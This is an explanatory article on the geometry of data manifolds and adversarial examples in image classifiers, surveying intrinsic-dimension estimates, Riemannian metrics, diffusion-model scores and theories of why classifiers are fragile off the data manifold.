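# Data-manifold geometry and adversarial examples in image classifiers

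## What are adversarial examples, data manifolds and Riemannian metrics?

An image classifier is a program that takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical parameters until it labels a large set of example images correctly. These networks also do well on new photographs, but an attacker can usually make them fail by altering a photograph slightly. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately changed by a small amount so that a classifier gives it a wrong label, although a person would label it the same as before. The difference between the changed image and the original is the *adversarial perturbation*.

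One geometric explanation for such perturbations is that photographs fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel grids, training constrains the network only in that region, and the perturbation may move an image out of it. Testing this explanation requires terms from the study of attacks and from differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces.

### Perturbations and their budgets

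A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The list is a point in *pixel space*, which has one axis for each number, and a perturbation $\delta$ is an arrow from one point to another.

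The word "slightly" in the definition needs a number before anyone can run an experiment. The usual *threat model* (the statement of what an attacker may do) puts a cap on one of two norms of the perturbation:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses the common L-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of greyscale 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. A change of 8/255 is eight steps on a 256-level brightness scale and is hard to see. A change of 0.3 is almost a third of the way from black to white and is easy to see, though the digit usually stays readable. The budget is only a proxy for the human judgement in the definition, and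 how good a proxy it is will matter a great deal.

Finding a perturbation within the budget is an optimisation problem. Let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as a network with parameters $\theta$ does worse at giving image $x$ its correct label $y$. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed outside, and repeats. Under an L-infinity cap one step is

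$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ does the pulling back. (It climbs the loss, so it descends on the negative loss, hence the name.) *Adversarial training* runs such an attack inside the training loop and fits the network to the perturbed images with their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defence as two halves of one problem,

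$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

in which the attacker solves the inner maximisation and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. The formula promises resistance only to the perturbations inside the chosen set. As the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) warns, adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

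### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a set that looks flat up close, as a smooth curve looks like a line and the Earth's surface looks like a plane. Its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, natural images lie on or near a set of far lower dimension than pixel space. That set is the *data manifold*, and its dimension is the *intrinsic dimension* of the data.

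The dimension of some collections is easy to count by hand. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a set of 698 greyscale pictures of one sculpted face, each 64 × 64 pixels. Two numbers give the camera's position and one gives the lighting, so three numbers should determine all 4,096 pixel values. Six of the eight estimators returned dimensions between 3.5 and 5.9, and the other two returned 10 and 26.

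Nobody can list all the factors that determine how photographs in general vary. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call the manifold hypothesis controversial in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, but repeat two observations that support it. Pixel values drawn at random almost never make a meaningful picture, so real pictures must occupy a small part of the space of possible images. Slightly changing a picture's contrast or brightness also produces other pictures close to it, so the part they occupy is connected, at least locally.

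They then measured the dimension. Their method rests on how fast neighbours accumulate: doubling the search radius around a point captures about twice as many data points on a curve, four times as many on a surface, and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions. Write $r_j$ for the distance from an image to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, and take the nearest $k$ of them. The local estimate $\hat d$ is one over the average logarithm of the ratios $r_k/r_j$:

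$$\frac{1}{\hat d}=\frac{\log(r_k/r_1)+\log(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\log(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1}.$$

In high dimensions, a point's near neighbours are all at almost the same distance from it, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. To check the method, Pope and colleagues took an image generator that turns 128 random numbers into a picture, held all but ten of the numbers fixed, and estimated a dimension of about ten. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 150,528 values per image, their estimates ranged from 26 to 43, depending on $k$.

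These figures are probably too low. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) tested the nearest-neighbour method on artificial images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, and it returned only 34 to 40. Their own estimator, which uses a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise), returned 98 on one such set and 100 on another. On MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. They checked these estimates with autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a bottleneck of chosen width and then rebuild it. The rebuilding error was still falling steeply at widths near the nearest-neighbour estimates and levelled off near the diffusion-based estimates.

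The newer estimates have problems too. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) used a different diffusion-based estimator and got an average of about 130 for MNIST, but found that estimates on images depend strongly on the architecture of the network used to compute them. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) used a refined neighbour method and found that its estimates were similarly sensitive to preprocessing. Rescaling ImageNet's koala pictures to a common contrast raised one variant of the estimate from 25 to 72.

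| Dataset | Values per image | Nearest neighbours (Pope and colleagues) | Neighbour distances and angles, two classes each (Huang and colleagues) | Diffusion models (Stanczuk and colleagues; Kamkari and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 14–20 | 66–152 by digit; about 130 on average |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 16–34 | – |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 21–59 | – |

Part of the spread may arise because dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. For a thin doughnut, the estimator of Kamkari and colleagues returns 2 at low noise, where the surface is visible, and 1 at higher noise, where the doughnut is indistinguishable from a ring. Photographs presumably have similar fine detail, which adds dimensions at small scales but amounts only to slight thickness at larger ones. So it would be a mistake to rely on any one number in the table. The conclusion that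 the dimension is far below the pixel count is much safer, because even 152 is less than a fifth of MNIST's 784 pixels, and the estimates for the photograph collections are around one per cent of the pixel count or less.

Experiments that controlled the intrinsic dimension of the data also give indirect evidence that real photographs have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than pixels. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on generated dog pictures and found that raising the intrinsic dimension raised the number of training images needed, while enlarging the pictures made almost no difference. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) reports that image generators likewise learned ten-dimensional data better than hundred-dimensional data at every sample size tried. Real photographs can be learned from a few hundred or a few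 thousand images per class, which would be odd if their intrinsic dimension were close to their pixel count.

### Tangent and normal directions

The surface of a sphere of radius 1 in three-dimensional space has two dimensions. At its north pole, the point (0, 0, 1), it has two independent *tangent directions*, which run along the surface towards (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third axis is at right angles to the surface there and is the *normal direction*. The number of independent normal directions is the *codimension*, here 3 − 2 = 1.

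A small straight step in a tangent direction leaves a curved surface only slightly. Moving 0.1 sideways from the pole leads to (0.1, 0, 1), which is $\sqrt{1.01}\approx1.005$ from the centre and so about 0.005 above the sphere. Moving 0.1 upwards leads to a point 0.1 above it. If both steps are ten times smaller, the sideways error becomes about a hundred times smaller, while the upward error becomes only ten times smaller. This is why a small tangent step is said to stay on the manifold.

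Suppose, for illustration, that a CIFAR-10 image lies on a manifold with 26 dimensions. The image then has 26 independent tangent directions. A slight rotation of the object would be one, and a slight brightening of the scene another. The codimension is 3,072 − 26 = 3,046. A random perturbation has on average 26/3,072 of its squared length in the tangent directions, which is under one per cent, so it is almost entirely normal to the manifold. An adversarial perturbation is not random, so its direction has to be determined by experiment.

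### Why Euclidean distance misjudges similarity

The threat model above measures similarity by the size of $\delta$, regardless of its direction. A small calculation shows how misleading this can be.

Suppose a 32 × 32 colour image has vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, with values alternating between 0.25 and 0.75. If the image shifts sideways by one pixel and the pattern continues at the edge, a person would hardly notice, but every light column becomes dark and every dark column light, so all 3,072 values change by 0.5. The L2 distance between the two images is $0.5\times\sqrt{3072}\approx27.7$. This harmless shift is about sixteen times as long as an attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 allowed, which has L2 length $(8/255)\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$. An attack of that size is enough to flip an undefended network's label on most CIFAR-10 images.

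| Change to the image | Change per value | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at the full 8/255 budget | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| One-pixel shift of a smooth ramp from black to white | 0.031 | 1.73 |
| One-pixel shift of faint stripes (0.45 and 0.55) | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| One-pixel shift of strong stripes (0.25 and 0.75) | 0.50 | 27.7 |

The stripes are an extreme texture, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. But the ramp is about as smooth as an image can be while still running from black to white, and even its shift is as large as the attack. Switching to the L-infinity norm doesn't help, since the ratios in the middle column are the same. Changing the budget doesn't help either, because any radius large enough to include the shifted stripes also includes every attack in the 8/255 budget and far stronger ones. As Azeglio and Di Bernardo (2025) explain in *What's Inside Your Diffusion Model?*, the problem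 is that Euclidean distance treats all directions in pixel space equally.

### Riemannian metrics and geodesics

Geometry has a standard way to make the cost of a step depend on where it starts and which way it goes. A *Riemannian metric* assigns to each point $x$ a symmetric positive-definite matrix $G(x)$, which varies smoothly from point to point. (Positive-definite means that every nonzero step gets a positive length.) The length of a small step $v$ taken at $x$ is

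$$\|v\|_{G(x)}=\sqrt{v^\top G(x)\,v}.$$

If $G(x)$ is the identity matrix everywhere, this is Euclidean length. Suppose the data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane and $G$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100. A horizontal step of 0.1 still has length 0.1, but a vertical step of 0.1, which moves away from the data, has length $\sqrt{100\times0.01}=1$, ten times its Euclidean length.

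In this example the matrix is the same at every point, which works because the data lie on a straight line. Gruffaz and Sassen (2025), in *Riemannian Metric Learning*, make the point that a single fixed matrix cannot follow data whose local shape changes from place to place, which is why $G$ has to depend on $x$. Once it does, the length of a long journey depends on the route. For a path $\gamma$ that starts at $\gamma(0)$ and ends at $\gamma(1)$, with velocity $\dot\gamma(t)$, one adds up the lengths of its small steps:

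$$\mathcal{L}(\gamma)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^\top\,G(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt.$$

The distance between two points is the smallest length (strictly, the infimum) over all paths that join them. A *geodesic* is a locally shortest path, meaning that every sufficiently short piece is the shortest path between its own endpoints. On a globe, the geodesics are arcs of great circles. The long way round from London to Paris along a great circle is therefore a geodesic, even though it is not the shortest path between the two cities.

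With Euclidean lengths, geodesics are straight lines wherever the data lie. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight line between two opposite points has length 2, which is shorter than the half-circle of length 3.14. If $G$ triples all lengths except in a thin band around the circle, the straight line has length nearly 6 while the half-circle still has length 3.14, so the shortest path now follows the circle. Similarly, Azeglio and Di Bernardo show that the straight line in pixel space between two handwritten digits passes through superpositions of both, while a geodesic under a suitable metric passes through legible digits.

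### The score and the denoiser

To build a $G$ of this kind for photographs one needs to know, at any point of pixel space, which way the data lie. The *score* carries that information. It is the gradient of the log-density of the data,

$$s(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x),$$

an arrow in pixel space that points in the direction in which images become more probable fastest.

If the data sat exactly on a thin manifold, the density would be zero everywhere else and its logarithm would be undefined. The remedy is to blur. Add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every value of every image, and the density of the noisy images,

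$$p_\sigma(x)=\int p(y)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,y,\sigma^2I)\,dy,$$

is positive at every point. Here $y$ is a clean image and $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell-shaped density of the noise around it. Differentiating under the integral brings down a factor $(y-x)/\sigma^2$, and dividing by $p_\sigma(x)$ turns the integral into an average over the clean images that could have produced $x$:

$$\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

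The average $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ is the guess at the clean image with the smallest expected squared error. A network trained to remove noise under squared error learns to approximate this average. So the score of the blurred density is the denoised image minus the noisy image, divided by the noise variance. Azeglio and Di Bernardo attribute this relation to the statisticians Tweedie, Robbins and Miyasawa, who worked on it long before it was used to generate images.

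Suppose the data are spread evenly along the horizontal axis, $\sigma=0.1$, and a noisy point lies 0.3 above the axis. The best guess at the clean point is the point directly below, so the score is $-0.3/0.01=-30$ in the vertical direction and zero in the horizontal. The score therefore points straight back at the data, and Stanczuk and colleagues prove that this holds in general for small noise.

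A diffusion model is a denoiser trained across a range of noise levels, so it gives the score at each of them. Many such models output an estimate $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise, scaled to unit variance, instead of the denoised image. The score is then $-\hat\epsilon/\sigma$, by rearranging the same identity. One call to the network gives the score at any point in pixel space, on or off the manifold. The user still has to choose $\sigma$. A large value blurs away the fine structure of the manifold, and Kamkari and colleagues note that learned scores become numerically unstable as the noise level approaches zero.

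## Why would a classifier be fragile in directions that leave the data manifold?

If the training images lie on a thin manifold, the training loss does not depend on a classifier's outputs at points away from it. The classifier's behaviour off the manifold could therefore be arbitrary, but it might still be flat in the normal directions, and then no small step off the manifold would change a label. An explanation of adversarial examples has to show why the classifier is steep in those directions.

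### Weights that training never changes

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes an output $f(x)=w\cdot x$ from a list of weights $w$ and takes the label, +1 or −1, from its sign. Let the loss be a function $L$ of $y\,f(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. For one training image $x_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w L(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)=L'(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)\,y_i\,x_i,$$

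which is a number times the image itself. Gradient descent therefore only ever adds multiples of training images to $w$.

Suppose all the images lie in a flat subspace of pixel space. The weights then have a part $w_P$ inside the subspace and a part $w_\perp$ at right angles to it. Every update lies in the subspace, so $w_\perp$ keeps its random initial value throughout training. It also has no effect on the output for any image in the subspace, so neither the training loss nor the test accuracy depends on it.

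With 3,072 inputs, data in 30 dimensions and initial weights of standard deviation 0.05, $w_\perp$ has 3,042 independent components and a norm of about $0.05\times\sqrt{3042}\approx2.76$. For an image whose output is 1, a step directly against $w_\perp$ lowers the output by 2.76 per unit of length. The output therefore reaches 0 after a step of length $1/2.76\approx0.36$, and any further step flips the label. A step of that length changes the 3,072 input values by a root-mean-square of 0.0065 each, less than two levels on a 256-level brightness scale.

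The length of the step depends on the size of the initial weights. A standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.018$ is closer to common practice and lengthens the step to about 1.0, which is still shorter than the 1.74 of a full 8/255 attack. If the weights start at zero, $w_\perp$ stays at zero and no step normal to the manifold changes the classifier's output.

*The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (Rocks and Mehta, 2021) describes least-squares regression with more weights than training points. The smallest weights that fit the data give the same predictions as projecting a new input at right angles onto the span of the training inputs and then predicting from the projection. The projection removes any part of the input perpendicular to the span, so changing that part doesn't affect the prediction.

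This protection fails once the model uses features other than the raw inputs. Suppose the training points lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, the target equals $x_1$, and the model can use only the single feature $x_1+x_2$. The best fit is $x_1+x_2$, which matches the target exactly on the data but changes as fast vertically as horizontally. Rocks and Mehta call the corresponding map an oblique projection. So the model's fixed features, as well as leftover initial weights, can make its output change steeply in directions off the data.

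### Tilted boundaries

Photographs don't lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 linear directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. The other 2,856 directions account for the remaining 5%. Because the images vary a little in those directions, training can change the weights there, which may make the classifier more fragile.

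Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, explained how this fragility arises in linear classifiers. Suppose two classes lie in a plane, where the first coordinate is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second varies around zero with standard deviation 0.01. The classifier $x_1$ separates the classes, and its boundary is at distance 1 from the point (1, 0). The classifier $x_1+10x_2$ also separates them, because the added term has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and almost never outweighs the first. But its boundary is at distance $1/\sqrt{101}\approx0.1$ from the same point, so the shortest adversarial perturbation is about ten times shorter even though accuracy is unchanged.

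Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each point to the class with the closer mean. Here the angle is about 84 degrees. They show that tilting the boundary along a direction of low variance can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without reducing performance. In their experiments, the amount of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) controlled the tilt. A heavy penalty brought the classifier close to the nearest-centroid one, while a very light penalty let it overfit the training data by tilting.

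Tanay and Griffin offered this account to replace one from 2014, in which Goodfellow and colleagues argued that high dimension alone makes linear models fragile, because a change of $\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ inputs can shift a linear output by an amount proportional to $n$. Tanay and Griffin object that the output also grows in proportion to $n$. To check, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again at 200 × 200. The L2 length needed to fool 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the root-mean-square change per pixel stayed at about 0.16.

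They also built a problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from both classes, learned to ignore the left half and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. Moving an image towards the boundary turned its right half grey, and moving it further turned it into a genuine member of the other class.

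That problem is also evidence against explaining fragility by codimension alone. The images vary in 5,001 of 10,000 directions, which leaves 4,999 normal directions, and the classifier is fragile in none of them. This is because training a support vector machine produces weights that are a weighted sum of the training images, so the weights have no component at right angles to the data.

If tilting causes the fragility, adversarial training should reduce the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions, which confines the loss gradient to the image manifold.

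### What the number of normal directions changes

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) credits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell with noting in 2018 how strongly the number of off-manifold dimensions affects the existence of adversarial examples. The linear example shows a milder effect than one might expect, because the norm of the leftover weights grows only with the square root of the codimension. If the data had 1,000 dimensions instead of 30, the norm would fall from 2.76 to 2.28. The wide disagreement among estimates of intrinsic dimension therefore hardly matters to this argument.

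Codimension has a much larger effect on how much of the manifold's surroundings the training images can cover. Suppose a defender makes the classifier correct everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of each training image. Take a new image on a locally flat part of the manifold, at distance $r<\varepsilon$ from the nearest training image, and consider all the points reached from it by normal steps of length up to $\varepsilon$. With $c$ normal directions, the fraction of those points that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the training image is

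$$\Big(1-\frac{r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)^{c/2}.$$

For $r=\varepsilon/10$ the fraction is 99.5% when $c=1$ and about two in ten million when $c=3{,}046$. So even a very dense training set covers almost none of the volume around the manifold. A classifier can still be right at points that no training image covers, as adversarially trained networks often are, but only because of how it generalises.

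### Two-layer networks trained on a subspace

Melamed and colleagues carried the orthogonal-weights argument over to a nonlinear network,

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x),$$

which has $m$ hidden neurons. Each neuron is active when $w_i\cdot x$ is positive and outputs zero otherwise (the ReLU function). The output weights $u_i$ are fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$, and gradient descent trains only the $w_i$, which start as Gaussian values of variance $1/d$ for $d$ inputs. The data lie in a subspace with $\ell$ normal directions. As in the linear case, each update to $w_i$ is a combination of training images, so the normal part of every $w_i$ stays as it was at the start.

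At any point $x_0$ in the subspace where $k$ neurons are active, they prove that the normal part of the gradient satisfies

$$\big\|\Pi_\perp\nabla_x N(x_0)\big\|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random start. With half the neurons active and the dimensions of the linear example, the bound is about 0.5. The outputs themselves stay modest, because the gradient of the logistic loss they use dies away once an image is confidently correct. A slope of 0.5 can therefore undo an output within a distance much shorter than the image's own norm.

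A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the label flips, since neurons may switch on or off along the way. A further theorem deals with this by constructing the perturbation. For a positive image, its direction is the sum of the normal parts of the weights of all neurons with negative $u_i$, minus the corresponding sum for neurons with positive $u_i$. In high dimensions the normal parts of different neurons are nearly at right angles, so each neuron responds mainly to its own term. Moving the image in this direction therefore raises the input to every negative neuron but not to any positive neuron. The same direction (reversed for negative images) can flip the label of any point in the subspace, and only the length of the step varies.

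This second theorem requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden neurons for an image with 3,072 values. Melamed and colleagues call this a technical limitation of their proof. The theorem's bound on the perturbation's length is also large. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have the opposing sign, the bound for an output of 1 is about 45, while a uniform mid-grey image has norm 27.7. The theorem shows how the perturbation scales as dimensions grow, but gives little information about the size of attacks on an actual CIFAR-10 network.

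The same analysis suggests two remedies. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, the normal gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$, so smaller initial weights make the network flatter in directions that leave the data subspace. An L2 penalty $\tfrac12\lambda\|w\|^2$ also helps because it multiplies the normal weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step of size $\eta$, and training on the data does not increase them. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, about 87,000 steps reduce the bound to $1/\sqrt d$. These results limit the slope at points in the subspace but do not prove that no adversarial perturbation exists.

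Experiments with three-layer networks agree with the analysis. Melamed and colleagues used points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and MNIST digits projected onto 32 linear directions. When the first layer started with smaller weights, projected gradient descent needed larger perturbations, whether it could move only in directions normal to the data's subspace or in any direction. Smaller initial weights made almost no difference to attacks confined to that subspace.

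Leftover weights are probably not the whole cause in practice. Image classifiers remain fragile even though they are routinely trained with L2 penalties, and real images vary at least slightly in every direction. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues propose that a trained network's decision boundary closely follows the whole curved image manifold, with shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. The usual drawing instead shows the boundary as a line between two clusters of points, as far as possible from both. They claim that training first brings the boundary close to the manifold in a fast *clinging phase*, then bends it around the individual images in a slower *dimpling phase*.

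Their argument for the clinging phase starts from a randomly placed boundary that passes above a region with images of both classes. The images of one class are already on the correct side and don't move the boundary. Those of the other class are misclassified, so each update moves the boundary down towards them. Where the boundary starts below the manifold, the updates move it up, so in both cases most of the movement is towards the manifold. Once the boundary is close, a steep slope in the normal direction lets shallow dimples separate neighbouring images of different classes, which is easier than bending the boundary sharply.

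The picture explains several odd properties of adversarial examples. The perturbations are small because the decision boundary is close to the images. They look like noise rather than the target class because they run at right angles to the direction in which images of that class lie. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which requires the boundary to bend more and may reduce accuracy on small clusters of images.

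It also gives a geometric reading of a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They perturbed each training image until one network gave it a wrong label, then trained a new network on the perturbed images with those wrong labels. The new network classified ordinary test images fairly well, even though all its training labels looked wrong. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

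Shamir and colleagues explain it by distances instead. Say the first network's boundary passes $\varepsilon$ below each cat. The attack moves the cat down by $2\varepsilon$, across the boundary, and gives it the other label. The fresh network has to put its boundary above the moved point. If it leaves the same gap of $\varepsilon$, its boundary ends up $\varepsilon$ below the original cat, where the first network had it, so the original cat is on the cat side. They note that this does not necessarily contradict the explanation from non-robust features.

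In their simplest tests, Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network on points from a line in the plane and from a flat sheet in three dimensions. In both cases the decision boundary moved close to the data in the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and later developed gentle dimples. They also report supporting evidence from natural images.

The synthetic tests have only one normal direction, so a boundary close to the data can only be above or below it. Photographs have thousands, so two boundaries can both pass close to every image and still be steep in quite different directions, and the model does not predict which one a network will learn. Training on thin data does not always make the boundary cling to it, either. When Melamed and colleagues trained on a flat sheet of data with small initial weights or an L2 penalty, the boundary was almost at right angles to the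 sheet. Melamed is an author of both papers, and the later one effectively proves part of the earlier picture for flat data while showing that it depends on how training starts.

### Why one network's perturbations fool another

An attacker who cannot inspect a network can often fool it with perturbations computed on a different one. This *transfer* is a hard test for explanations of fragility. In the linear example, two classifiers with independent random starts have leftover weights nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{3042}\approx0.018$. A normal step that lowers the first classifier's output by 1 changes the second's by only about 0.02. If leftover weights were the only cause, perturbations would hardly transfer between separately trained networks. Tilting explains transfer better, because the low-variance directions are a property of the data, and two networks trained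 on the same images could tilt along the same ones.

Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, give a mathematical model in which the shared cause is the manifold's shape. They write a two-class classifier as a product $f(x)=f_b(x)\,\phi(x)$. The factor $f_b$ carries what the classifier has learned about the classes. The other factor depends only on the distance from $x$ to the manifold $\mathcal M$:

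$$\phi(x)=\frac{r-\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal M)}{r+\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal M)}.$$

The function $\phi$ equals 1 on the manifold, falls to zero at distance $r$ and is negative beyond that, so the label flips once an image is further than $r$ from the manifold. Suppose two classifiers have the same $\phi$, and the classes are far enough apart that $f_b$ cannot change sign within the attacker's budget. Then any perturbation within that budget that flips one classifier's label must make $\phi$ negative, which flips the other's label too. This holds even if the first classifier has the classes wrong, which matches the observation that inaccurate networks can produce perturbations that transfer.

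Curvature matters because points further than $r$ from the manifold may be hard to reach where the manifold bends back on itself. Chen and Liu prove that every image has an off-manifold adversarial example if $r$ is less than a constant $\Delta$, the distance from the manifold within which every point has a unique closest point on it. If $r$ is larger, some images may have no such example within the perturbation budget, which Chen and Liu see as a reason transfer attacks often fail.

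The model's weakness is that it assumes a network flips its label at a fixed distance from the manifold and that two networks share that distance. It doesn't show that training would produce either property, which is what most needs explaining. When Chen and Liu replace the product with ReLU networks that approximate it, they can no longer guarantee transfer, only that the second network's confidence drops.

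### Splitting the risk into normal and on-manifold parts

Real attacks may combine normal and tangent movement, so it is useful to know whether defending against each separately would be enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, define the adversarial risk $R_{adv}(\varepsilon)$ as the probability that a random image has a misclassified point within L2 distance $\varepsilon$. The normal risk $R_{nor}(\varepsilon)$ counts only points reached by a straight normal step, and the in-manifold risk $R_{in}(\varepsilon)$ counts only points on the manifold. The standard risk $R_{std}$ is the ordinary error rate. Total risk is at least as large as either part, because the attacker may use both kinds of step. For budgets below the constant $\Delta$ they also prove an upper bound:

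$$R_{adv}(\varepsilon)\le R_{std}+R_{nor}(\varepsilon)+R_{in}(2\varepsilon)+\mathrm{NNR}(\varepsilon).$$

The doubled budget comes from the triangle inequality. A perturbed point is within $\varepsilon$ of the original image and within $\varepsilon$ of its closest point on the manifold, so that closest point is within $2\varepsilon$ of the original. The last term, the *nearby-normal risk*, is the probability that an image is safe from normal steps and from on-manifold steps but has a neighbour on the manifold that is vulnerable to a normal step. The attacker can then move along the manifold and away from it at the same time.

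Zhang and colleagues show by example that the extra term can be the whole risk. The data fill the interval from 0 to 1 on a horizontal axis in the plane, and all have the same label. The decision boundary runs high above the interval, at height 1, except for $n$ narrow dips to height $\varepsilon/2$, each of width $1/n^2$. (A mirror image of it runs below.) Only images directly under a dip are vulnerable to a vertical step, so the normal risk is $n\times1/n^2=1/n$. But when there are many dips, every image has one within a sideways distance of $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\varepsilon$, and a diagonal step to it has length at most

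$$\sqrt{\tfrac34\varepsilon^2+\tfrac14\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 100 dips, the normal risk is 1%, the in-manifold risk is zero and the adversarial risk is 100%.

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that total risk can be nonzero when both parts are zero. Their example proves something slightly weaker, because the normal risk only tends to zero as the dips multiply. When the normal risk is exactly zero, another part of their theorem removes the extra term and leaves $R_{adv}(\varepsilon)\le R_{std}+R_{in}(2\varepsilon)$. If the in-manifold risk at $2\varepsilon$ is also exactly zero, then so is the total, because an image that is already misclassified counts towards the in-manifold risk and $R_{std}$ must therefore be zero too. The near-zero case matters more to a defender, since no test on a finite set of images can establish that a risk is exactly zero.

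They suggest that training against normal perturbations alone might therefore be enough. Their toy experiments confirm the inequality but give that strategy little support. On a flat sheet in three dimensions, with a wavy border between the classes and perturbations limited to 0.5, a network trained on normal perturbations had a normal risk of 0.4%. Its total risk was 25.0%, compared with 24.7% for an ordinary network and 18.6% for an adversarially trained one. The two classes touch, so points near the border can be attacked along the sheet even if the network resists normal perturbations.

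### How much of pixel space a network calls "cat"

In their March 2026 preprint *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli directly measure how trained networks behave off the data manifold. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all images that it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and climb the gradient of the class's log-probability, clipping the values to the range from 0 to 1, until the confidence passes 90%.

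They then compute the *participation ratio* of the samples,

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. Equal variance in three directions and none elsewhere gives 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2.

| Network | Values per image | Images the network is confident about | Natural images of one class |
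|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, scene descriptions, full size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues replaced the confidence threshold with a threshold on the similarity between image and caption. A caption of random letters gave a perceptual manifold about as large as a real caption did. Nearest-neighbour estimates, which are only lower bounds here, were also far larger for the networks' perceptual manifolds than for the natural classes.

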